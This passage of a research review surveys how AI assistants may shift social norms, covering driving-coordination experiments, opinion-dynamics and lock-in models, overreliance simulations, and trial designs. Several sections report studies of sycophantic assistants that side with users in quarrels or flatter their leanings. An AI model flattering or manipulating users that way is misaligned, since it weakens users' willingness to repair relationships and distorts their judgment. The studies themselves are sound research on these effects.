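In August 2026, news reports made the larger claim that customer-service chatbots lead people to behave more like machines. The source is a paper in the journal *AI & Society* by researchers in Britain, Denmark and Sweden, who call the effect "robotoid humanness". The University of Birmingham's *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots* presents this as a finding, but describes a theoretical framework. In this framework, a customer acts, the robot responds, and after many repetitions the customer picks up the robot's manner. According to Tangermann's *Alarming Study Suggests That Using AI Is Turning Humans More Robotic* (2026), nobody has yet tested the framework in the real world. The reports therefore provide no measured effect on customers or society.

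The idea is still plausible, given how readily people copied a chatbot's words in the picture game. Christakis similarly worries that children who hear their parents bark commands at a voice assistant may learn to address people the same way. Researchers could test both ideas cheaply, for example by having customers settle a complaint with either a chatbot or a person and then recording how politely those customers speak to the next human clerk.

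### How a helpful default stopped drivers taking turns

The clearest case of a helpful default changing a norm comes from an experiment with toy-sized robot cars. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), 300 people drove the cars over the internet in pairs. Each pair's cars approached each other on a single-lane road ten times in a row. Drivers earned more the sooner they arrived. A driver who swerved off the road let the other pass but lost 75 percent of their speed. If the cars crashed, both drivers earned nothing for that round.

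Let b be the most a driver can earn and c the cost of swerving, which is smaller than b. One driver's earnings are then:

| | Other driver goes straight | Other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Goes straight** | 0 | b |
| **Swerves** | b − c | b − c |

If the drivers take turns giving way, each earns b − c/2 on average, which is more than if both swerve every time. But one driver has to give way first and trust the other to do so next time.

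Some cars had autosteering, which swerved at the last moment if the driver did not. When both drivers went straight, they now earned b − c* instead of zero, where c* is the cost of the automatic swerve. If c* is no greater than c, a driver never earns less by going straight, whatever the other does. Other cars had autobraking, which stopped the car once before an obstacle and left the next move to the driver. Half the pairs could also send the messages "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows how often drivers took turns, as a percentage of rounds, with 15 pairs in each condition:

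| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 24.7 |
| Autobraking | 7.3 | 32.0 |
| Autosteering | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Autosteering reduced crashes, got drivers to the goal 2.5 seconds sooner and earned them about 12 cents more per round. An inspector who looked only at each driver's results would have approved it and missed that drivers stopped taking turns and seldom sent messages.

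The condition with both kinds of assistance helps test whether the new payoffs alone explain why drivers with autosteering stopped giving way. In that condition, the automatic swerve reduced a driver's payoff more than a voluntary one did, so taking turns was worthwhile again. Drivers with messages still took turns in only 5.3 percent of rounds. Shirado and colleagues suggest that drivers who could leave the decision to the machine no longer saw the encounter as a shared problem.

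The loss also seemed to outlast the assistance. In 15 further pairs, the researchers switched autosteering off after five rounds and told the drivers. Over the next five rounds, the drivers gave way no more often than the researchers would have expected had it stayed on (p = 0.826). The test was small and short, so it could have missed a recovery. These pairs had also never driven together without autosteering before it was switched off, so they had failed to develop a norm rather than lost one. Another 15 pairs started without autosteering and gave way much less once they received it, but nobody tested whether they would recover after it was removed.

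In the driving experiment, autobraking increased the share of rounds in which one driver gave way from 34.6 to 48.6 percent among pairs without messages, although Christakis, in his essay, blames both autobraking and autosteering for eroding reciprocity. The effect seems to depend on whether the machine supports a person's decision or replaces it. By analogy, an assistant that asks what upset a colleague might do less to weaken the habit of apologizing than one that writes the apology, but the experiment did not test conversation.

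Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, repeated the game with 120 new pairs, using real and virtual cars. Autosteering again reduced turn-taking, though they warn against generalizing too far from such games. Both experiments measured how people acted with money at stake, which is stronger evidence than survey answers. Together they show that a helpful default can stop two strangers from cooperating. Norms may be harder to change in a society, where many more people can learn them from family and neighbors and criticize those who break them.

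### Do flattering assistants discourage apologies?

An assistant's behavior policy also affects how readily it takes the user's side in a quarrel. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models posts by people whom readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

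Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments in which people received either a reply that justified their behavior or one that condemned it. Afterwards, participants rated their willingness to repair the relationship on a seven-point scale:

| Experiment | People | Reduction in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 28% |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | 21% |
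| Live chat about a real past quarrel | 800 | 10% |

The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured stated intentions by having people rate statements such as "I should apologize for what happened". The researchers did not check whether anyone later apologized. They did examine messages that participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, which is closer to measuring behavior. Of the participants who received the condemning reply, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault in their message, compared with 50 percent of those who received the flattering one. But writing such a message for a study is easier than apologizing in person.

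The experiments also had no neutral assistant, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologize. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral assistant, removing affirming language from its replies. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a flattering assistant did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blame is not the same as willingness to apologize, but the result is reason to doubt that flattery accounts for the whole gap.

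The main trial lasted three weeks and included 1,364 people, some of whom discussed personal dilemmas with an assistant in 12 sessions. Participants who used a flattering assistant rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used a neutral one. They reported spending as much time with other people as before. In a separate experiment with 592 people, one flattering conversation led participants to expect that a friend, relative or partner would take slightly more effort to understand them (d = 0.18).

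That result concerns an expectation, and norms consist of expectations. If many people came to expect instant understanding from their friends, and their friends knew it, the norm for a supportive conversation would have changed. So far, the evidence covers only users, not their friends, and relies on self-reports.

Flattery may have only a small direct effect on how often people apologize. As a rough calculation, if the person at fault consults a flattering assistant in 5 percent of quarrels, and this lowers the chance of an apology in those quarrels by 25 percentage points, the gap in the written messages, then the share of all quarrels that end in an apology would fall by 1.25 points. Most people wouldn't notice a change that small. The true direct effect could well be smaller, because the 25 points come from a comparison with an assistant that condemned the user.

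The indirect effect could be larger. Someone who never gets an apology may be slower to offer one in the next quarrel, including to people who have never used an assistant. To measure this, researchers would have to follow both people in each quarrel, which none of these experiments did.

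## How well can simulations and expert forecasts predict the long-run effects?

Most of the experiments on opinions, skills and apologies lasted between a few minutes and a few months. A developer choosing a default wants to know its effect after several years, which deployment simulation can't show because it stops after one reply. Researchers can instead build a model of a population and run it for as long as they like, or ask experts what they expect.

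The oldest kind of model is a set of equations. It represents each person's opinion as a number and uses a rule to calculate next week's number from this week's. The modeler has to assume that the rule is right and that a single number fairly summarizes an opinion.

An agent-based model replaces the equations with a population of simulated people, or agents, who each follow a few simple instructions. Agents can differ from one another and react to what their neighbors do. But the modeler has to decide which actions the agents can take, how they choose among them, and which other agents they can observe.

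More recently, researchers have had language models play the people in simulations. They describe someone to the model, such as a retired teacher who dislikes taxes, and ask it to answer as that person would. This saves them from writing rules for behavior, but they have to assume that the model's answers match how the real person would react. That is a strong assumption for long-run effects. Nobody has yet lived with a capable assistant for ten years, so the model has no accounts of that experience to learn from.

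### Two models that agree for a month

Suppose that everyone in a country talks to the same assistant, which always expresses the same view v on some question. Let x be a person's opinion this week and x₀ the opinion that person started with. In model A, each person moves 1 percent of the way toward the assistant's view every week. In model B, each person is also pulled 4 percent of the way back toward their own starting view:

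Model A: next week's opinion = x + 0.01(v − x)

Model B: next week's opinion = x + 0.01(v − x) + 0.04(x₀ − x)

Model A is a simple relative of the DeGroot model, in which people repeatedly average the opinions around them. Model B follows the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people also stay attached to an opinion of their own. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), an overview of the field, describes this attachment as permanent.

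In model A, the distance between any two people's views shrinks by 1 percent each week. Variance depends on squared distances, so the share that remains after t weeks is 0.99²ᵗ. In model B, each person's view settles where the two pulls balance, one fifth of the way from its starting point to the assistant's view. After t weeks, the distance between any two people's views is (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95ᵗ) times its starting value, and the share of variance that remains is the square of that factor.

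| Weeks of use | Fall in variance, model A | Fall in variance, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| 12 | 21% | 18% |
| 26 | 41% | 27% |
| 52 | 65% | 34% |
| 208 | 98% | 36% |

After four years, nearly everyone in model A agrees with the assistant, while in model B most of the original disagreement remains and will persist. But the two models are almost identical after four weeks, when the spread has fallen by 7.7 percent in model A and 7.3 percent in model B. By the earlier formula for changes in spread, a trial would need about 1.4 million people per group to detect that difference. Even that trial would fail to tell the models apart in practice, because nobody knows beforehand how strong the assistant's pull is. If the pull in model A were 0.94 percent a week instead of 1 percent, its fall after four weeks would match model B's.

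Longer trials are much better at distinguishing the two models. Suppose researchers find that variance has fallen 27 percent after six months. A version of model A that fits this result predicts a fall of 47 percent after a year, while model B predicts 34 percent. Roughly 3,000 people per group would probably be enough to distinguish these predictions, if the measurement errors at the two dates are unrelated.

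Researchers can also take the assistant away and see whether opinions drift back, as they would in model B but not in model A. In the test where an assistant praised social media, about 84 percent of the effect seemed to survive each week, which would mean a weekly pull back of 16 percent. With the assistant's pull still at 1 percent, variance would then fall by only 11 percent in the long run. But the plausible range for the surviving share ran from about 50 to 100 percent, and 100 percent is model A, so the long-run fall could be anything from 4 percent to nearly the whole variance.

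Both models also assume that the assistant's view does not change. In the chats reported in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), the gap between the user's and chatbot's views narrowed from 3.5 to 1.7 points on a rating scale, mostly because the chatbot moved toward the user. If an assistant moved halfway toward each user's view, its pull on users would be half as strong. In model A, variance would then fall by 88 percent after four years instead of 98 percent, so the assistant's movement alone does not prevent near-agreement.

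### When the assistant learns from the people it influences

The retraining loop may also change the assistant's view from one version to the next. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add this loop to the DeGroot model. Everyone starts with a noisy private estimate of some fact. From then on,

a person's next belief = (1 − β) × average belief of the people they listen to + β × assistant's output

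assistant's next output = ρ × its current output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of everyone's beliefs

Here β is how much a person relies on the assistant, and a low ρ means the developer updates it quickly. The model can't forecast homogenization because, under mild conditions, its assumptions lead everyone to the same belief with or without an assistant. It can show how far that shared belief ends up from the best available answer, which is the average of the private estimates.

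Some ways of weighting the training data reliably bring the shared belief closer to that answer when the assistant is updated slowly, but when updates are too fast, no range of weights does so across all the social networks and patterns of use that the researchers consider. People who mostly talk to their own group already hear its beliefs repeated, and a quickly updated assistant learns those repeated beliefs and repeats them back to the group. Assistants trained on a single community or topic avoid this problem.

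A real assistant that is slow to update would go out of date, but one in this model never does, because people receive evidence only at the start and the fact never changes. The model therefore doesn't show that developers should retrain less often.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, let people keep gathering evidence, and find that a population can still settle permanently on a false belief. A user's opinion enters the assistant's training data and comes back in its answers, and the user mistakes it for independent confirmation. Let λ₁ be the weight that training gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the assistant's, where 1 means treating the other's belief as being as trustworthy as one's own. With N − 1 users and one assistant, false beliefs lock in when

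(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Below this threshold, everyone eventually learns the truth, but above it, confidence in the recycled belief grows exponentially while new evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, too slowly to correct it.

With 100 users, lock-in requires both weights to be just over 0.1. With ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, lock-in would be almost unavoidable under the same formula, which suggests that the weights can't stay fixed as the number of users grows. Qiu and colleagues note that people give each member of a large group less weight. The forecast therefore depends on how fast that weight falls, which the theory does not specify. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the assistant learns from sources other than its users.

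Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in 837,989 real conversations with OpenAI's models. Over the year, the moral, political and religious ideas in people's own messages became less varied among GPT-4 users but more varied among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downward when the site switched to newer versions of the models, as the hypothesis predicts, though for one of the three switches the result depended on how they measured variety. They don't know why these drops occurred and call the evidence early.

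Other models concern the supply of knowledge. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) uses Peterson's term "knowledge collapse", which means a gradual narrowing of the information available to people. This could happen if people stop producing knowledge for each other. For example, when a programmer asks an assistant about a bug instead of posting on a public forum, the exchange leaves no public answer for others to find. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines an economic model of this process by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar. In the model, good AI advice leads people to put in less effort, which shrinks the stock of public knowledge. The AI's advice then gets worse because it draws on that stock.

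This collapse happens only if people cut their effort sharply once the assistant meets their immediate needs. If curiosity, professional standards or employers keep them working, public knowledge survives. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a related model in which the benefit of AI declines as people use it more, and they can end up worse off than before AI. Such models help identify what to measure, which here is how much effort people withdraw. The experiment in which people skipped fraction problems after losing an assistant gives a little evidence about this, but only over 15 minutes.

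### Do people stop checking when others do?

In August 2026, Biswas, in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, published an agent-based model of how a population might come to accept AI answers without checking them. It has 400 agents who each face 100 tasks in a row. For every task, an agent can solve the problem alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the answer and check it. The agent estimates what each option is worth:

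- Solving alone is worth the agent's chance of success, minus the effort.
- Accepting is worth the agent's current trust in the AI, minus a small cost.
- Checking is worth more than accepting when the AI is likely to be wrong and the agent is good at spotting mistakes, minus the cost of checking.

Agents usually, but not always, pick the best option. If one option is worth 0.1 more than another, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1, they choose it 2.7 times as often. They then revise their trust. An agent who checks the answer learns how good it was, while one who accepts it without checking gets a weaker and overly favorable impression.

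Agents who learned from each other's results developed similar levels of trust in the AI, but on average they relied on it no more than before. Overreliance grew when Biswas added social proof, which raises the value of accepting an answer by s times the share of an agent's neighbors who accepted an answer unchecked on the previous task. With a poor AI and hard tasks, agents checked answers 29 percent of the time when s was 0 and 0.2 percent when s was 0.6.

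Whether this change is sudden depends on the version of the model. In a simplified version with identical agents who choose only between accepting and being careful, the share u who accept settles where

u = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(su − c)))

θ is how decisively agents pick the better option, and c is the advantage of being careful when nobody else accepts unchecked answers. With θ = 10, s = 0.6 and c = 0.3, the share of agents who accept unchecked answers can settle at 7 percent or 93 percent, depending on where it starts. A small push could move the population from one level to the other, and it would stay there after the push ended.

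The jump disappears in the full simulation, where agents differ and their trust keeps changing. Checking declines smoothly as s rises, and agents who start out trusting reach the same state as agents who start out suspicious. Biswas therefore expects real overreliance to build gradually. It may not always do so, since the staff in the earlier example of office apologies also differed from one another and their norm still changed abruptly. The outcome depends partly on how much people differ and in what ways, which a developer would have to measure.

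Biswas also tried remedies in a population where visible carelessness had a strength (s) of 0.3 and agents checked only 4 percent of the time. Making other agents' checking visible raised that rate to 100 percent. Cutting the effort of checking by three quarters raised it to just 12 percent. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because visible checking had a strength of 1.0, more than three times that of visible carelessness. With weaker settings, the recovery was only partial.

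Biswas did not fit the model to any data, but compared it with three broad patterns. The first two were that agents lost trust after they saw a poor AI make mistakes and gained trust in a good one, as real people do. The third was the spread of unchecked use, which is hardly an independent test because the social-proof rule produces it. The results give a reason to look for social proof in workplaces, but they don't show whether s in a real one is closer to 0.05 or to 0.5.

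### A simulated community that searches too narrowly

The case of the ten city planners who mostly recommended the same traffic scheme raised the question of when agreement is worth its risks. Another August 2026 simulation partly answers it for scientists. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) models 100 research teams that each make 20 yes-or-no decisions. A team developing a drug might decide, for example, which screening software to use and how to recruit patients. In the main version, how well each decision works out depends on nine other decisions, so a choice that helps one team can hurt another.

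In each round, a team has a 10 percent chance of looking at its most successful neighbor. Otherwise it either asks an AI, at a rate the researchers set, or tries changing one decision within its own expertise. It adopts a change only if its results improve. The AI covers ten of the 20 decisions and advises every team to copy those ten from the team currently doing best.

This uniform advice reduced the variety of strategies by 25 percent on average. Whether the loss mattered depended on how closely the AI's half of the problem was linked to the other half. When at least 80 percent of the links between decisions stayed within one half, low or moderate use of the AI improved the final results. When 70 percent or fewer did, the AI brought little or no benefit, and heavy use made results worse. Teams either settled on an early leading strategy before anyone had found a better one, or spent their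 time on advice that did not suit their other decisions.

Communities with broad expertise often did better with the AI in the first tenth of the simulation and worse by the end, so results from a trial that stopped early would have favored the policy that eventually did harm.

The 25 percent figure measures how quickly variety disappeared during the simulations. It doesn't mean that science with AI would remain 25 percent less varied, because nearly every simulated community, with or without AI, ended up with all its teams using one strategy. The simulated teams also know at once whether a change is an improvement, so bad advice sets them back only a round. Real researchers may not discover for years that a method was flawed, and Fazelpour and colleagues expect the harm in practice to be greater.

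Fazelpour and colleagues tested two changes to the AI's behavior. Choosing at random among the top tenth of teams helped only when the problem was separable. Telling each team which single change would most improve its own strategy helped under a much wider range of conditions, and at low rates of use it preserved or slightly increased variety. This personalized AI had complete information about a team's other decisions and the exact payoff of every change, though moderate errors did not alter the general pattern. They warn against taking the result as an endorsement of personalization, because the simulated agents have no beliefs that a personalized assistant could reinforce.

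### Can language models stand in for people?

Simulations that use language models are easier to test, because researchers can give the same questions to real people. The most consistent problem is a lack of variety. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated respondents with the World Values Survey, a large international opinion poll. Across 27 questions, the simulated answers had only about 24 percent of the variance of the real ones. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most studies that measured variety also found less of it among language-model agents than among people. A developer who studied homogenization with respondents like those in the first paper would start with about three quarters of the real variance already missing.

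*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) finds that language models poorly reproduce how people's answers to different questions go together. All the models did worse than a simple statistical method that uses the correlations between answers. Correcting the totals for each question narrowed the gap but did not close it, so giving each question the right spread of answers would not solve the problem.

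Simulated people also give in to each other too easily. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) had 2,788 Americans discuss contested topics in groups of four, then had language models play the same people with the same starting opinions. On a six-point scale, the standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 among the real people and by 0.34 among agents played by Llama 3.1 8B. Training the model on transcripts from other groups reduced the fall to 0.06, slightly less than in the human groups. A DeGroot equation fitted to the data also predicted too much convergence in public posts, 0.37 compared with 0.08 among the real people. This is evidence against model A, which, like the DeGroot equation, leaves out people's attachment to their starting views, but the discussions lasted only half an hour.

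In a second part of the lock-in study, Qiu and colleagues had a small OpenAI model play 100 agents that repeatedly consulted an authority, which summarized the agents' own beliefs. On all four topics, the agents converged on an extreme view. The feedback loop may have caused this, but language models that play people tend to converge anyway. The simulation therefore can't show how much the loop contributed, but the same experiment with human participants would.

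Simulations can help a developer choosing a policy predict the direction of its effects, but they are less reliable for size. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports correlations between simulated and real effects of about 0.85 in one set of experiments and 0.5 in another, though the simulated effects were too large. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that some models could reproduce the direction of an effect but not reliably its size.

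Researchers often can't check a simulated effect because nobody has run the real experiment, so they check whether the simulated answers look realistic. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this approach on an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries, each of whom received either one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change or none at all. Three language models predicted individual answers almost as well as ordinary regressions fitted to the human data. But their estimates of the effects of the messages and exercises were off by about 9 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 for the regressions. Across countries, the realism of the simulated answers was only weakly correlated with the accuracy of the estimated effects (a correlation of 0.10).

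Choosing the instructions that gave the most realistic answers made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. The models also overstated how much people act on their beliefs. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o mini.

Li and Ji used small models that are now old, and current ones may do better, but they would have to be much more accurate. The eight-week experiment on covert argument found a shift of about 1 point, and a simulation that is typically off by 9 points cannot usefully predict an effect that small. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that such simulations are mainly good for finding patterns and suggesting hypotheses. That seems right for now, especially since *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based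 Modeling?* (2025) found that some studies had validated their agents only by asking people or another language model whether the behavior seemed believable.

### What experts expected from flattering advice

Experts can draw on knowledge that no model contains, and researchers have compared experts' expectations with a measured effect of AI advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied whether an assistant that tends to agree with its users makes their choices differ more. In March 2026, they recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing savings, forecasting a company's earnings and judging a policy that raises both incomes and prices.

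Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or talked for a few minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Some chatbots behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT, while others were instructed to make users feel confident about their leaning. The researchers measured the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. If flattery moves people further in the direction they already leaned, the gap should grow.

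The ordinary chatbot tended to agree with and flatter users in all 30 tasks, and about 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet the gap shrank by 0.216 standard deviations, about a fifth of its size without a chatbot. The estimate pointed toward convergence in 25 tasks, with at least moderately strong evidence (p < 0.10) in ten of them. Only one task, on how much people would pay for coffee, showed comparable evidence of divergence.

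Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science. Of these, 84.7 percent correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, and 82.3 percent expected such a chatbot to make people's choices diverge. The choices instead converged, and only 10 percent of the researchers had expected convergence at least as large as the measured effect.

These forecasts should be compared with a convergence of 0.134 standard deviations, which is smaller than the main result. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so someone who already leaned toward one couldn't show a stronger preference through their choice. The survey therefore asked experts to consider how certain participants would be in those tasks, and the 0.134 figure also accounts for certainty. Even on this measure, the effect is in the opposite direction from what most experts predicted.

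The most likely reason is that the chatbot's answers contained useful information as well as flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, people who used it made smaller errors. People also converged more in conversations where it stated more facts. Those who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, perhaps because they had learned to discount its praise. The experts seem to have considered the flattery but given too little weight to the information. Similarly, an equation gives wrong predictions if it leaves out people's attachment to their own views.

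Even many of the experts who predicted convergence did so for a reason the experiment contradicts. Nearly three quarters of them expected flattery to backfire, which would mean that a more flattering chatbot brings people closer together. The chatbot instructed to be more supportive produced almost no convergence (0.033 standard deviations, which could easily be chance). Flattery pushes choices apart, but at ordinary levels the chatbot's information outweighs it.

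However, only 10.4 percent of all the experts predicted a backfire. Most therefore seem to have been right, or at least not to have predicted the opposite, on the question a developer faces, which is whether a more flattering policy would keep people further apart than a less flattering one.

### How much does one failed forecast count?

The survey shows that a large majority of informed people can be wrong about even the direction of an effect. A developer who relied on the experts' consensus would have wrongly expected the ordinary chatbot to do harm. The size of the majority adds little reassurance, because the 249 predictions were not independent. Researchers who read the same papers and worry about the same mechanism tend to make the same errors, just as similar assistants tend to lean the same way.

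There are three reasons not to make too much of the failure. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that asking experts about sycophancy just before asking for their predictions may have led them to overestimate its importance. The 30 tasks also test one underlying prediction, so they don't amount to 30 separate failures. And papers in which experts are wrong are more interesting than papers in which they are right, so published comparisons may exaggerate how often experts fail.

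A rough calculation shows how much one wrong forecast should reduce confidence in experts. Suppose that experts either predict the direction of such effects correctly 80 percent of the time or do no better than a coin toss, and that both possibilities seem equally likely at first. A wrong forecast has a 20 percent chance in the first case and a 50 percent chance in the second, so seeing one raises the probability that the experts are no better than a coin toss from 50 to 71 percent. That is a substantial change, but a single correct forecast on another question would lower the probability to 61 percent.

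The experiment also does not establish that assistants will bring people together over the years. It measured choices made immediately after a short conversation, mostly on matters where people had little personal stake. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that flattery may have a larger effect in politics or personal conflicts. The 0.134 convergence after one chat could grow, fade or reverse over repeated chats.

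Researchers would need many more forecasts with known outcomes to learn how far to trust experts on questions like these. If the true success rate is around 80 percent, it takes about 60 independent questions to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. Researchers could collect that many within a year or two if the questions were about the effects of a few minutes with a chatbot. Forecasts about the effects of five years of use can't be scored until the five years have passed, and experts who predict short-run effects well may not predict long-run effects as well.

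## What can be learned after release, and will it come in time?

After release, researchers can observe how people and institutions react to an assistant. But they still have to work out what would have happened without it, and a release to everyone leaves them nobody to compare with. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports that the Chinese retailer Alibaba tested a customer-service AI on some of its workers from August 15 to 31, 2024, and gave it to the rest the next day. Seventeen days may be enough to measure how fast workers handle chats, but researchers can't compare the skills of workers with and without the AI after two years, because by then both groups will have been using it.

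### Holding some people back

A long-term holdout group is a small random share of users who keep the old version of a product for years. Facebook has done this with advertising, showing no ads to a random 0.5 percent of its users during a nine-year experiment. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 53,166 people and found that users with and without ads valued Facebook about equally.

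An AI developer could do the same with a behavior rule. OpenAI replaces its models every few months, but it could keep giving a holdout group the same instruction on moral commentary each time. Half a percent of ChatGPT's weekly users would be 6 million people. If researchers could interview them all, that would be more than enough to detect a 0.1-point shift in opinion, which requires 3.92 million people per group.

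Developers already run short experiments on how an assistant behaves. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,586 new users of a chatbot platform to either a warm, empathetic persona or a plainer one. The warm persona led to 24.2 percent more rounds of chat. The study measured how much people used the service and what they produced with it. To turn it into a holdout study, the platform would have to keep the groups apart for years and also ask users about their beliefs and habits. No large developer is known to have done this for a behavior rule.

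Like other trials of individuals, a holdout would still measure only *a*, the effect of a person's own use, and miss most of *b*, the effect of living among other users.

Staged release by region can capture part of *b*. Suppose an assistant starts volunteering opinions on contested questions in one region in January and in another a year later. During that year, support for a congestion charge rises from 50 to 53 percent in the first region and from 46 to 48 percent in the second. The estimated effect is

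(53 − 50) − (48 − 46) = 1 point

The subtraction removes lasting differences between the regions and any national trend. It is valid only if support would otherwise have risen equally in both, which is more plausible when many regions get the change in a random order. *When Less Is More* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to study a firm that cut its target for employees' AI queries from 200 to 100 at different times in different branches. A developer could stagger the release of a new default in the same way.

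So far, regions have mostly chosen for themselves whether to join early. OpenAI is introducing its education products country by country, and its *Edu for Countries* lists Estonia, Greece, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates in the first cohort. Governments that volunteer early probably differ from those that wait. In the United States, New York City and Los Angeles have restricted generative AI in classrooms, while Miami-Dade has given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high school students, according to Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026). A comparison of these districts would have the same problem, and a student in New York can still use a chatbot at home. A staged release also allows a comparison only until the last region joins, so a one-year delay cannot reveal an effect that takes five years to appear.

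### Randomizing whole schools

When a tool operates across a whole school or hospital, researchers may not be able to limit it to particular people. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) therefore recommends randomizing whole groups, such as schools or hospitals. This is cluster randomization, the same method that assigns whole towns to a policy.

If the answers of two students at the same school have a correlation of q, a trial that interviews m students per school needs 1 + (m − 1)q times as many students as a trial of individuals. This is the earlier formula for towns, rewritten to count people. With m = 1,000 and q = 0.02, the factor is 1 + 999 × 0.02 = 20.98, or about 21. A trial of individuals needs 39,200 people per group to detect a 1-point shift, so a trial of schools needs:

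| Students interviewed per school | Sample grows by a factor of | Students per group | Schools per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20.98 | 822,416 | 823 |
| 100 | 2.98 | 116,816 | 1,169 |
| 20 | 1.38 | 54,096 | 2,705 |

Including more schools and interviewing fewer students at each greatly reduces the number of interviews needed. But each school has to adopt its assigned policy for all its students, or the trial won't measure what students pick up from one another.

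Estonia is running what may be the largest trial of an assistant's behavior policy. Apolitical's *AI Leap* describes an app that OpenAI and the University of Tartu built for the country's 154 upper secondary schools. The app is based on ChatGPT but has a different default. A student who asks for an essay about Greek gods first has to answer questions, such as what the essay is for. Educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for good tutoring, and the team adjusts the app when it falls short of them. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* describes the study as a 12-month randomized trial with about 20,000 students. Apolitical expected findings in 2026.

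OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) does not state whether the trial randomizes students, classes or schools. The choice affects both what the trial can measure and how precisely. With 10,000 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 2.0 percentage points on a yes-or-no question if it assigned students individually, or about 3.7 points if it assigned whole schools, with q again at 0.02. By March 2026, only 7,700 students had activated their accounts. If use stayed at that level and students without active accounts were unaffected, the share of users giving a particular answer would have to change by almost 10 points to move the average by 3.7.

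Before the program, between 64 and 90 percent of Estonian students already used tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork, so most students in a comparison group would be using an ordinary assistant. That makes the trial less useful for measuring how AI affects learning, but more useful to a developer choosing between two defaults.

A smaller trial at the University of Maryland has already produced results. In fall 2025, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomized 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 students, and gave some of their classes an AI tutor (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). In comparisons between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor, and participation in online activities, such as discussions and quizzes, was 0.90 standard deviations lower. In classes that had the tutor, students who used it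 were more likely than nonusers to report asking their instructor fewer questions. A trial that randomized students within a class could have missed part of these changes, because a discussion with fewer participants is worse for everyone in the class.

Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level, possibly because there were few instructors. If q were 0.2 for grades, 2,379 students spread over 30 instructors would provide only as much information as 143 unrelated students.

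Researchers can separate *a* from *b* by varying the share of people in each town who get policy A. If half of a town's residents are on A, the other half experience only the effect of living among A users. Comparing that other half with residents of a town where nobody is on A gives an estimate of *b*/2, at least for effects that spread within a town. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) used this design for job counseling in 235 areas of France. It found that counseled young people gained jobs partly at the expense of those who weren't counseled, as in the earlier example of the better cover letter. Nobody appears to have used the design for an assistant's behavior.

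### Outages and bans

An outage or a ban takes the assistant away from everyone at once, unlike a withdrawal test. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two business days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time, so the recovery does not show that programmers had learned to work without the assistant.

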